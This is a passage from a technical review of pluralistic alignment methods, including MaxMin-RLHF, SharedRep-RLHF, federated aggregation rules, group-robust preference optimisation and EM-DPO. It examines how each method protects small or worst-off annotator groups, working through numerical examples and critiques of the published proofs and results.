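**Linear and bounded rewards.** If a reward must be a weighted sum of features with no constant term, a developer can't simply add 10 to it. Zhong and colleagues include a constant, but use the same one for every group, so it can't change which group has the lowest reward. Mukherjee and colleagues assume linear rewards with limits on both the weights and the features.

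This fixes a zero point, but the choice of zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, and the options are summaries of 100, 200 and 300 words. Group A's reward is the length and group B's is minus the length, so A's rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and B's are −1, −2 and −3. Group B's reward is always lower, so MaxMin chooses the 100-word summary. If the developer instead measures length relative to the 200-word average, A's rewards become −1, 0 and 1, B's become 1, 0 and −1, and MaxMin chooses the 200-word summary. Both versions are linear and predict the same choices. In a real reward model, the features come from inside a language model, and their zero point has no particular meaning. Limits on the size of the rewards rule out an offset of 10 but may still allow one of 0.5.

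Alamdari and colleagues rescale each person's rewards so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes any constant added to a person's rewards, and the running example already uses this scale. Rescaling also treats every group's best outcome as equally good and its worst as equally bad, so a group that barely cares which policy is chosen has the same claim as one with a great deal at stake.

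The result also depends on which responses count as possible. Suppose we add a response d, which is worth 0 to group A and −9 to group B. After rescaling, group B's values for a, b and c rise to 0.90, 1 and 0.96, so B looks well off under all three. The MaxMin policy then gives response a 72% of the time and response c 28%, and group B's risk on the original scale rises from 0.364 to 0.83, even though the policy never uses d. A language model can produce any text, including text far worse than anything a developer would deploy, so there is no natural worst response to fix the scale. It would be more sensible to use the range of responses that the reference policy normally gives, but that is also a choice.

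Some tasks do have a natural scale. Srewa and colleagues train models to predict how groups answer survey questions, and score each prediction by how closely it matches the group's actual distribution of answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match for any group, but open-ended conversation has no score that means the same thing for every group.

**Ranks instead of rewards.** Alamdari and colleagues also propose scoring a policy by the share of all possible policies that a person likes less. Shifting or rescaling someone's rewards doesn't change this share. In the running example, the policy that maximizes the lowest share among the groups gives response c about 95% of the time and b otherwise. Each group prefers it to 64% of all possible policies. But the shares depend on which responses are listed, so adding several paraphrases of response a would change the result.

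The Nash bargaining rule maximizes a product of rewards instead of the lowest group's reward. Park and colleagues point out that it can subtract each person's minimum reward before multiplying. Adding a constant to one group's rewards then has no effect, and doubling one group's rewards doubles the product for every policy, so the choice stays the same. In the example, the rule selects "always c". However, it doesn't guarantee the best possible outcome for the worst-off group, and it still needs a minimum reward for each group.

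A developer can instead minimise the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is how much less reward it gets than it would under its own best policy. Adding 10 to group B's rewards raises both its best achievable reward and its actual reward by 10, so its regret stays the same. The alignment gap in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is already a regret, with the penalty included. They use it to show that pooled training fails a group, but their algorithm maximises the lowest reward, so adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which policy it chooses.

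Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards, which in a Bradley-Terry model depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose two groups care equally about a pair of responses, but one group's annotators are careful and pick their favourite 95% of the time, while the other's are hurried and pick theirs 73% of the time. The fitted reward differences are 2.9 and 1.0, so getting the less preferred response would count as almost three times as much regret for the careful group.

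## When the worst-off group is small, and what protecting it costs the others

MaxMin-RLHF also needs enough data from each group to learn its reward. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues, varying the minority's share of the feedback from 1% to 20%. The smaller the share, the worse the resulting policy served the minority. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the feedback.

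### Why small groups get unreliable rewards

MaxMin trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons. For linear rewards, and leaving out a small correction term, the error in the estimated weights is at most proportional to

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / N_u )

where d is the number of features, N_u is the number of comparisons from group u, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons. A group with a 1% share supplies 100 and a group with a 20% share supplies 2,000, so the bound is about 4.5 times larger for the first group. GPT-2, which served as the reward model for the film reviews, represents text with 768 features, so 100 comparisons can't even pin down all the weights.

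The bound depends on the number of comparisons a group supplies, not its share of the data, so 20% isn't a general threshold. With ten times as much data, a 2% group would supply as many comparisons as the 20% group did, and should do about as well.

Bad estimates can hurt the majority too, because MaxMin trains the policy on whichever reward looks lowest. In a second film-review experiment, the majority wanted only short reviews, and the minority wanted mainly positive ones. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the majority scored between 0.45 and 0.59 under MaxMin, depending on the minority's share, but 0.85 when the policy trained on the true rewards.

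### Learning shared features from everyone

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that different groups care about the same few traits in different proportions. A group's reward is

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

Here φ(x, y) is the list of d features. The matrix B condenses them into K traits and is learned from everyone's comparisons. Only the K weights in w_u are specific to the group. They are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the traits were correctness and brevity, for example, a group with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would care mostly about brevity. The policy is then trained to maximize the lowest group reward, as in MaxMin.

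The method requires knowing each annotator's group. Because weights can't be negative, preferences for long and short answers must be separate traits.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error now falls with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, so that even a tiny group gets an accurate reward. This can't be true in general. With two groups and two traits, one trait can be the first group's reward and the other the second group's. The best fit to the comparisons is then the same as with separate reward models, and the minority's error again depends on its own data. The proof fails because it treats one group's error as if it were the same for every group. The experiments all had two groups and at least two traits, so any gains must come from something else. One likely explanation is that training makes only a few passes over the data, so the majority's comparisons shape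 the shared layer early on and the minority's reward starts from there.

Sharing can still help when there are many groups and few traits. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, a theoretical paper from 2020, bounds the error on a new task by roughly

d·K / (n₁·T) + K / n₂

where T other tasks have n₁ examples each and the new task has n₂. Suppose 20 groups supply 500 comparisons each, a small group supplies 100, and there are 768 features and 5 traits. Ignoring constants, the two terms add up to 0.43, compared with 768/100 = 7.7 for the small group alone. The second term depends only on the small group's own data, so it remains however much the others supply.

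The other groups must also differ enough for their comparisons to reveal every trait. Park and colleagues assume this in their version of the method, which gives each person a set of weights, and *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) likewise requires diverse tasks. If only the small group cares about a trait, the trait can't be learned from the other groups' comparisons.

A worst-group method must also identify which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the data this requires grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in entropy (how widely a policy spreads its probability) between the groups' ideal policies. Halving Δ would take about 16 times as much data. But the calculation relies on a lemma that the group with the lowest reward has the ideal policy with the highest entropy. The earlier example of summary lengths contradicts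 this lemma, because the two ideal policies are mirror images with equal entropy, yet group B always has the lower reward.

### Results by minority share

The table shows the minority's results, with MaxMin first and SharedRep second. The win rate is how often a policy's response scored higher, by the minority's standard, than one from a policy trained on the true rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews: score | Reviews: win rate | Maths: score | Maths: win rate |
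|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 21% → 25% | 0.239 → 0.310 | 20% → 30% |
| 5% | 0.628 → 0.690 | 25% → 26% | 0.137 → 0.288 | 5% → 25% |
| 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 28% → 32% | 0.194 → 0.293 | 11% → 29% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 → 0.277 | 31% → 25% |
| 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 24% → 31% | 0.296 → 0.270 | 32% → 23% |
| Policy trained on true rewards | 0.808 | – | 0.415 | – |

In the maths experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved school problems. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to detailed, Socratic explanations. The headline gain of "up to 20%" is the rise in win rate from 5% to 25% when the minority's share was 5%. When its share was 15% or 20%, SharedRep did worse than MaxMin.

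The maths results don't follow the theory closely. MaxMin served the minority better at a 1% share than at 5%, and SharedRep did slightly worse at 20% than at 1%. Training runs probably differ a lot by chance, so the exact share at which one method overtakes the other is unreliable.

In the film reviews, SharedRep helped at every minority share, but mostly by improving brevity, which both groups wanted. The minority's score is 70% positivity and 30% brevity, and the majority's is brevity alone, so comparing the two scores shows where the gain came from. At a 1% share, brevity rose from 0.445 to 0.693, which accounts for about three quarters of the minority's gain. Positivity, which only the minority cared about, rose from about 0.65 to 0.68 at that share but fell from 0.74 to 0.71 at a 20% share. We would expect this if a model can learn from the majority's data only the traits that the majority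 cares about. SharedRep therefore helped much less where the minority disagrees with the majority, which is mostly where a minority needs protection.

The third experiment used a dialogue dataset. The minority wanted only helpfulness, and the majority put 70% of the weight on harmlessness. SharedRep raised the minority's win rate by 1 or 2 points. But the majority had the lower score here, and at a 1% minority share its score fell from −0.119 to −0.329, a worse result than MaxMin's by the worst-group objective.

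Other methods reuse the majority's data in different ways. *PAFO* trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons and then continues training it on the minority's. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) learns a small set of basic rewards, so that later annotators need only new weights on those rewards. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) discards the minority's comparisons that agree with a general reward model, then gives the divergent ones lower training weights to reduce the influence of undesired responses. The lower weights guard against careless or harmful labels, but they may also weaken the preferences that set the minority apart.

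### Averaging, following the minimum, and adapting the weights

Once each group has a reward, a developer must decide how to combine the rewards. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several rules for doing this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their federated setting, groups keep their preference data and send only scores to a central server. Each group was a country in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. The model answered survey questions with either a probability for each option or a ranking of the options. Each country's small model then scored how well the answer matched its population's views, and the server combined the scores into one reward for PPO.

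With G groups and scores r_g, the main rules are:

- **Average:** (1/G) · Σ r_g
- **Minimum:** the lowest r_g
- **Adaptive:** the average if the scores are nearly equal, and otherwise log( (1/G) · Σ exp(α_g r_g) )

The average gives every country the same weight, whatever its population. The minimum applies to each question separately, unlike in MaxMin.

The adaptive rule sets its weights from a running record h_g of how well the model has served each group:

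α_g = exp( (1 − h_g) / T ) / Σ_k exp( (1 − h_k) / T ), with T = 0.1

Suppose two groups have records of 0.8 and 0.6, which give them weights of 0.12 and 0.88. If their current scores are also 0.8 and 0.6, a small improvement for the second group raises the combined reward about 11 times as much as the same improvement for the first. As the second group's record improves, its weight falls. The formula is adapted from one by Park and colleagues, in which a positive α favours the best-served group and a negative α favours the worst-served. The adaptive rule's α_g are all positive, so its protection comes entirely from the differences between their values.

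To decide whether scores are nearly equal, the server calculates 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²) for each question and averages the results. The 2025 study switched to plain averaging when this fairness index reached 0.9. This threshold is loose, since two groups with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 meet it. The index was already 0.97 or 0.98 on two of the main measures before preference training, so the adaptive rule was probably just plain averaging much of the time. With one of the rewards, the adaptive rule and plain averaging gave the same results on most measures.

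The rules differed more when the model had to rank the options. With a reward that gives more credit for getting the top places right, the overall score was 0.61 for the adaptive rule, 0.58 for the average and 0.53 for the minimum. The worst-off country did best under the average, scoring 0.47, compared with 0.45 and 0.44 under the other two rules. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule gave the worst-off group the highest score, but the figures they quote are the overall scores.

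### Gains and losses of APPA

In 2026 the same researchers published APPA, a version of the adaptive rule that raises the threshold to 0.99. They tested it on the country surveys and on surveys of US demographic groups. Each cell below gives the average score across groups, then the worst-off group's score.

| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, countries | Gemma 2 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
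| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Probabilities, US groups | Gemma 2 2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| Ranking, countries | Gemma 2 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
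| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Ranking, US groups | Gemma 2 2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The largest gain for the worst-off group over averaging was 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461, when Gemma ranked options for countries. APPA's average score was higher than the minimum rule's in every row of the table. The table omits one combination, Qwen predicting probabilities for US groups, where the minimum rule averaged higher, at 0.823 compared with 0.780 for APPA. The researchers suggest that a model as small as Qwen may respond too weakly to the adaptive weights.

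APPA also did worse than the minimum rule on the worst-off group's score when Llama and Qwen ranked options for US groups. With Gemma on the same task, it did worse than averaging on the average score. For Gemma and Qwen, the worst-off US group did slightly better before preference training, at 0.318 and 0.239, than under any of the three rules afterwards.

Most of the table gives little evidence of how much the other groups lose when the worst-off group is protected. The average rule trains directly for the average score, so if training worked perfectly, no other rule could beat it on that score, yet APPA did in 10 of 11 rows. The minimum rule sometimes left the worst-off group with a lower score than the average rule did, which is just as odd. APPA's reward may be easier to learn from, or the runs may vary by chance.

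For Llama, the minimum rule helped the worst-off group but lowered the average. On the country rankings, the worst-off group gained 0.014 compared with averaging, while the average fell by 0.075. On the US rankings, the gain was 0.024 and the loss 0.041. The losses are large relative to the gains, but each result comes from a single task, and the rule was hard to train.

### Groups of 1% to 5%

Small groups fare worse in real preference data. *MixDPO* (2026) trained a small Llama model with DPO on two datasets of human feedback and grouped annotators by education. Annotators with less common education levels tended to have lower preference margins, meaning the model favoured their chosen responses less strongly. The overall average hid this because those groups supplied few comparisons.

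The federated experiments don't test protection for small groups. Every group had equal weight, and the US groups included men, White people and Southerners. Men scored lowest under APPA among the eight groups plotted for Gemma. The experiments also used each group's preference predictor both to train the policy and to evaluate it. If a predictor had little data on a small group and misjudged its preferences, the policy could score well for that group while serving its members badly.

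For a demographic group, the simplest remedy is to recruit more of its members. In a panel of 1,000 people, a 1% group has 10 members. Adding 190 more would give it 200, as many as a 20% group would have in the original panel, and would enlarge the panel by only 19%. But a developer can't target a preference group that nobody has identified, so including 200 members of a hidden 1% group would take a panel of about 20,000.

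More data would not reduce the loss to everyone else. In the running example, switching from "always a" to the policy that is best for the worst-off group means that each member of group A loses 0.364 points and each member of group B gains 0.636. If group B is 20% of users, group A loses 2.3 points in total for every point that group B gains. If group B is 5%, the loss is 11 points, and at 1% it is 57. The worst-group objective gives the same policy in all three cases.

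Making other users worse off to protect a 1% group is hard to justify unless its members have far more at stake, as the students who need the Pell Grant might. A group-conditioned policy would avoid making others worse off, but it still requires a reliable estimate of what the small group wants.

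## Reweighting groups by their training loss: Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues train a group-conditioned policy from comparisons, without reward models. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, gives more weight during training to the groups the policy currently fits worst. Its acronym, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimisation, the unrelated algorithm in Ali and colleagues' experiment, so this report uses the name "robust training" from here on.

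### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Robust training adapts group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest average loss among the groups in the training data. A model with a low loss in every group will do well however common each group turns out to be.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the algorithm that Ramesh and colleagues build on. They tested it on three tasks in which most examples contain a misleading clue. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background does well on average but fails on those photographs. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-off group.

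| Task | Smallest group's share of the data | Standard training | Fixed weights by group size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 1.2% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 0.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The fixed weights made every group count equally, however few examples it had. Equal weighting failed on the sentence task, probably because groups also differ in how hard they are to fit, and only adaptive weights adjust for that.

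The gains depended on not fitting the training data perfectly. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, which leaves no group with a high loss for the weights to correct. With standard settings, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on the hair task at 41.1%, the same as standard training. Stopping early raised it to 88.3%. A language model can also memorise comparisons, so preference training can have the same problem.

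All three tasks have correct answers, so a model that ignored the misleading clue could serve every group. Preference groups, however, may want different responses to the same prompt.

### The objective and the weight update

Ramesh and colleagues deal with this by adding the group's label to the prompt. Write x_g for prompt x with the label of group g, and L_g(π) for the policy's average DPO loss on that group's comparisons. The objective is

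min over π, max over α of Σ α_g L_g(π)

where the weights α_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so this is the same as minimising the largest L_g. It amounts to a game in which one player chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the weights to raise it.

Robust training avoids MaxMin's problem with arbitrary reward levels, because a constant added to a group's rewards cancels out of the DPO loss. But it compares groups by how well the policy predicts their choices, which isn't the same as how well off they are.

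Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, and calculate its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by exp( η · (N / N_g) · ℓ ), where N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the number from that group, and η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce ℓ, by an amount proportional to α_g · N / N_g.

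Suppose group A supplies 800 comparisons and group B 200, both weights are 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the algorithm draws a comparison from B with a loss of 0.9, it multiplies B's weight by exp(0.1 × 5 × 0.9), or 1.57, where 5 is N / N_g for B. After rescaling, B has a weight of 0.61 and A has 0.39. A comparison from A with the same loss would have raised A's weight only to 0.53, but the algorithm draws from A four times as often. The factor N / N_g cancels the effect of group size, so over time the weights follow the groups' accumulated losses.

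Ramesh and colleagues prove that, after T steps, the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most an amount proportional to

√( N / (N_min · T) )

where N_min is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. If one of two groups supplies 1% of the data instead of half, the same bound takes 50 times as many. Picking a group at random and then one of its comparisons would replace N / N_min with the number of groups, which is never larger. The researchers prove this too, but they chose to draw from the whole dataset because it was more stable numerically.

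The proof requires the loss to be convex in the policy's parameters, with bounded values and slopes. These conditions hold if training changes only a language model's last layer and the reference policy gives every response equal probability. The paper's language-model experiment adjusted all layers, so it doesn't meet them. The bound covers only the loss on the training data, and it applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, whereas the algorithm returns the final ones.

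### What the group label changes

When prompts include group labels, "what should I read, asked by group A" and "what should I read, asked by group B" are different prompts. A policy with unlimited capacity can answer each one separately, so it can minimise every group's loss at once. That policy minimises both the average loss and the largest loss, so the group weights make no difference.

The paper's second proposition rests on this fact. Like MaxMin, Ramesh and colleagues consider a policy that maximises the lowest group reward minus the Kullback-Leibler penalty, but their prompts are labelled. They prove that one solution is the ordinary solution from which DPO starts, applied to each labelled prompt. Requiring robustness at this stage adds nothing, because no group has to give anything up for another. Substituting this solution into the worst-group reward loss gives the same training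 objective as before.

So the groups compete over the parameters of one network, rather than over a common answer as they do under MaxMin. An update that improves the answers for Nigeria can worsen those for Japan. The groups also compete over how much influence their data has before training stops. In the running example, robust training could give group A response a and group B response b, provided the system is told who is asking.

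Without labels, Group Robust Preference Optimization would do badly there. The two groups make opposite choices on every pair, so any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. The larger of the two losses is smallest when both equal log 2, or 0.69, which happens only if the policy is identical to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, always giving c would again be better for both groups, but it predicts their choices less well. Minimizing the worst group's training loss can therefore miss a compromise that minimizing the worst group's risk would find.

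### Tests on artificial groups

Ramesh and colleagues first used an artificial problem with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In one version, the groups supplied 20% and 80% of the data. In another, the groups were the same size, but one compared very similar responses and the other very different ones, which made the first group's preferences harder to learn. A third version combined the differences in size and difficulty.

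"Group Robust Preference Optimization" tests robust training with DPO and with identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO measures how much the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses has grown relative to the reference policy. Its loss is the squared difference between this growth and a fixed target, 1/(2β), so training doesn't push the gap towards infinity.

In the main set-up, robust training had the lowest worst-group loss in all three versions. It also had the lowest worst-group reward error, which is the reward a group loses when it gets the response the model ranks highest instead of the best one. When only the group sizes differed, fixed weights did almost as well. Adaptive weights were most useful when one group was harder to learn than the other, as in the sentence task.

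The appendix contains a less favourable result from an alternative set-up, in which the groups want different things but the features that describe the responses are the same for both, so the policy can't tell which group is asking. When the groups also differed in difficulty, robust IPO lowered the worst-group loss but had a larger reward error than ordinary IPO. Robust DPO still had the lowest reward error. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the IPO result to overfitting. Another possible cause is that IPO sets the same target for every comparison, so a group that compares nearly identical responses will have a high loss even if the policy ranks them correctly. Robust IPO will then give that group extra weight that doesn't help it.

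### Survey answers from five countries

The language-model experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. The researchers took 572 items from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan, held out a fifth for validation and testing, and trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on the rest. Each prompt named the country, and the model answered with a letter.

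Averaged over five runs, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO and a higher worst-group accuracy (the share of pairs the model ranks correctly). The accuracies were about 70% to 75%. The gap between the best- and worst-fitted countries also narrowed. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test set, a tenth of the data, has only 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. With 71 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 5 points in a single run.

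The two worst-fitted countries were the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data. The model already ranked their answers least accurately before preference training began. Robust training raised the weights of these two countries and lowered the others. It therefore compensated for the model's uneven initial knowledge of different countries, which is useful but different from protecting a minority that the majority outvotes. The test didn't include a version with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive weights added.

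In the training data, the preferred response was always the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. If 40% of Egyptians chose one answer, 35% a second and 25% a third, every comparison would favour the first, and the answers of the other 60% would appear only as rejected responses. Robust training could therefore reach a perfect score for Egypt while disregarding the answers most Egyptians chose.

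*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) shows the effect on the same survey collection. For one question, a model trained with DPO favoured a belief that 56% of the group held, while a model trained with a method designed to preserve the spread of beliefs within a group also produced one that only 8% held. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and US data, DPO made the match between the model's distribution of beliefs and the real one worse than ordinary training on example answers did. The distance between the two distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.352 after DPO, 0.122 after ordinary training and 0.068 after the other method.

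### When a group's loss can't fall

Brodkey and colleagues criticize robust training because it bounds the largest group loss but not how far each group is from the best result it could get. Their own method offers a guarantee relative to each group's best result.

If members of a divided group agree on which of two responses is better only 71% of the time, no policy can bring their average DPO loss below 0.60. Members of a united group agree 98% of the time, so their loss could fall to 0.10. The largest group loss is at least 0.60, so the objective has the same value whether the united group's loss is 0.10 or 0.60. At β = 1, with a reference policy that gives the two responses equal probability, a loss of 0.10 means that the policy gives the response most of the united group prefers 98% of the time. A loss of 0.60 means that it does so only 55% of the time, compared with 50% before training.

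The weight update makes this worse. If both losses are at their minimum and η is 0.01, the divided group's weight will be about 150 times the united group's after 1,000 more steps. Nearly all of the training then goes to a group whose loss can't fall any further. The united group's loss rises only if these updates change the model's answers for that group, but if they do, the objective doesn't penalize the increase until the loss reaches 0.60.

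*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a formal example. A model must estimate a number for two groups and can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. The true value is 0.1 for everyone in group 1. In group 2, it is 0 for half the members and 1 for the other half, so even the ideal estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

| Estimate | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Group 1's excess over its best option | Group 2's excess over its best option |
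|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which raises group 1's loss a lot and lowers group 2's very little. Minimising the largest excess selects 0.3. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found the same pattern in simulations. As some groups' unavoidable loss grew, group DRO moved towards those groups and its largest excess rose.

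A group can have a high minimum loss without being divided. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) proves that two groups from the same population can have different minimum losses just because the data contain more information about one of them. In preference training, a label such as "retired nurses in Lagos" might predict choices much better than "people in Asia", and robust training would then favour the group with the vaguer label.

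The obvious fix is to subtract each group's minimum loss before comparing groups. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this, but it requires estimating each minimum, which is hard for a small group. Subtracting the minimums can also lead to a bad choice. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one option gives group 1 a loss of 0.5 and group 2 a loss of 0.9, while a second gives group 1 slightly more than 0.5 and group 2 only 0.4. Minimising the largest excess selects the first option, because a third option would give group 1 a loss of 0, and group 1's slightly higher loss under the second option then decides the choice. Minimising the largest loss selects the second option, which most people would probably prefer.

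### Trading the worst case against the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and offer a compromise:

(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g L_g(π) + χ · max over g of L_g(π)

Here μ_g are fixed group weights, such as equal weights, and χ ranges from 0, which gives a fixed-weight average, to 1, which counts only the worst group. In the paper's artificial problem, raising χ lowered the worst-group loss and raised the average loss, as expected. The developer chooses χ.

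This answers part of the objection. With two groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, each group always keeps a weight of at least 0.25, so leaving the united group at 0.60 now counts against a policy. But the formula still doesn't distinguish a group that has reached its minimum loss from one that the policy serves badly. Suppose one model gives groups A and B losses of 0.60 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.50 and 0.30. B's minimum is 0.10. For any χ above 1/3, the second model scores better under the compromise, whatever A's minimum is. If A's minimum is 0.50, choosing the second model raises B's loss by 0.20 to remove a shortfall of only 0.10 for A. If A's minimum is 0.10, A is far from its best under both models and has a much stronger claim to the improvement. A developer could choose χ to suit one of these cases, but would need the minimum losses to know which case applies.

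### Tests from 2026

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested group reweighting as one part of a larger method. Their version of reweighting includes robust training as a special case. They used two small models and five kinds of test data, some of which differed from the training data in the mix of groups, the wording of prompts or the preferences themselves. Compared with ordinary DPO, reweighting changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points, raising it in six of the ten comparisons and lowering it in four. When only the mix of groups changed, the case that group DRO addresses, accuracy went from 76.2% to 76.8% for one model and stayed at 83.4% for the other.

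This is weak evidence about protecting people, because the groups were six clusters of similar texts, not sets of annotators who disagreed. It fits Ramesh and colleagues' own caveat that robust training helps little when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. In all five settings on the smaller model, making training robust to prompt changes raised worst-group accuracy more than reweighting did.

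*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test in which groups did differ in difficulty. The researchers used DPO to train a separate model on survey answers from each of several demographic groups, with the same training budget for each. They then measured how often the model's top answer matched the group's most common one. Every group improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for every attribute they studied. Low-income people and people who had never married started almost level with the groups they were compared with, and ended up the best served.

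Since each group had its own model, competition over shared parameters can't explain the gaps. Some groups' answers were easier to learn from the same starting point. Robust training on a shared model would shift weight to the groups that lagged. Whether that would help them depends on whether they were learning slowly or were already near the lowest loss they could reach, which can't be determined from their current loss alone.

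## One policy for each hidden preference type, combined by largest regret

A policy trained for a single group provides a benchmark for how well a shared policy serves that group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this benchmark without group labels. Its method infers preference types from people's choices and trains a policy for each type. It then looks for one shared policy that minimizes the largest regret across the types, relative to those policies.

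### Inferring the types

The first half of the method, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation-maximisation. MaxMin-RLHF uses a similar procedure to sort users among reward models, but assigns each user to a single group. EM-DPO needs no reward models and can divide a person among several types. The only information it uses about people is which choices came from the same person.

The developer picks a number of types K, makes K copies of the reference policy, and repeats two steps:

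1. For each person i and type k, calculate the probability γ_ik that the person belongs to the type:

   γ_ik = η_k · P_k(i) / Σ_j η_j · P_j(i)

Here η_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the population. P_k(i) is the probability of all of person i's choices under type k's policy, computed using DPO's link between policies and rewards.
2. Set each η_k to the average of γ_ik over all people. Then train each type k's policy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting person i's choices by γ_ik.

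Identical copies would give everyone the same probabilities, so the researchers start from a rough grouping made by a standard clustering algorithm.

The choices of the user described earlier had a probability of 0.50 under the first type's model and 0.07 under the second's. If the two types are equally common, EM-DPO gives this user a weight of about 0.88 for the first type and 0.12 for the second. If only 20% of people belong to the first type, the user's weight for that type falls to 0.64. This weighting is probabilistically correct, but it means a small type loses part of its ambiguous members' data to larger types.

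Chidambaram and colleagues write that expectation-maximisation has better theoretical guarantees than hard assignment, but they acknowledge that it is sensitive to its starting point and may converge to a poor solution. Shirali and colleagues object that EM-DPO lacks guarantees. The developer must also choose K, the number of preference types, and memory use grows in proportion to K. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types in both of their experiments, although one of the datasets contained only three.

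### Calculating regret from the policies

DPO's formula turns each type's policy π_k into a reward, r_k(x, y) = β log( π_k(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The regret of type k under a shared policy π is then

R_k(π) = average of r_k over π_k's responses − average of r_k over π's responses

The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, so regret avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem with arbitrary reward levels. It still depends on the scale of each type's rewards.

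A type's own policy is also an imperfect benchmark, because it maximises reward minus the Kullback-Leibler penalty. A regret near zero can therefore mean that the benchmark is weak. In the running example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, group A's own policy gives response a only 47% of the time and has an average value of 0.72 to the group. "Always a" has a value of 1 to group A, so its regret is negative, and the method counts it as zero. "Always c" has a regret of only 0.02 for group A and 0.09 for group B.

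### Choosing weights over the policies

The second half of the method, min-max regret aggregation, comes in several versions. The simplest keeps the K trained policies and chooses fixed odds for a lottery over them. The developer first fills in a table with the regret R_kj of each type k under each policy j. If the lottery picks policy j with probability w_j, type k's regret is Σ_j w_j R_kj, and the task is to find

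min over w, max over k of Σ_j w_j R_kj

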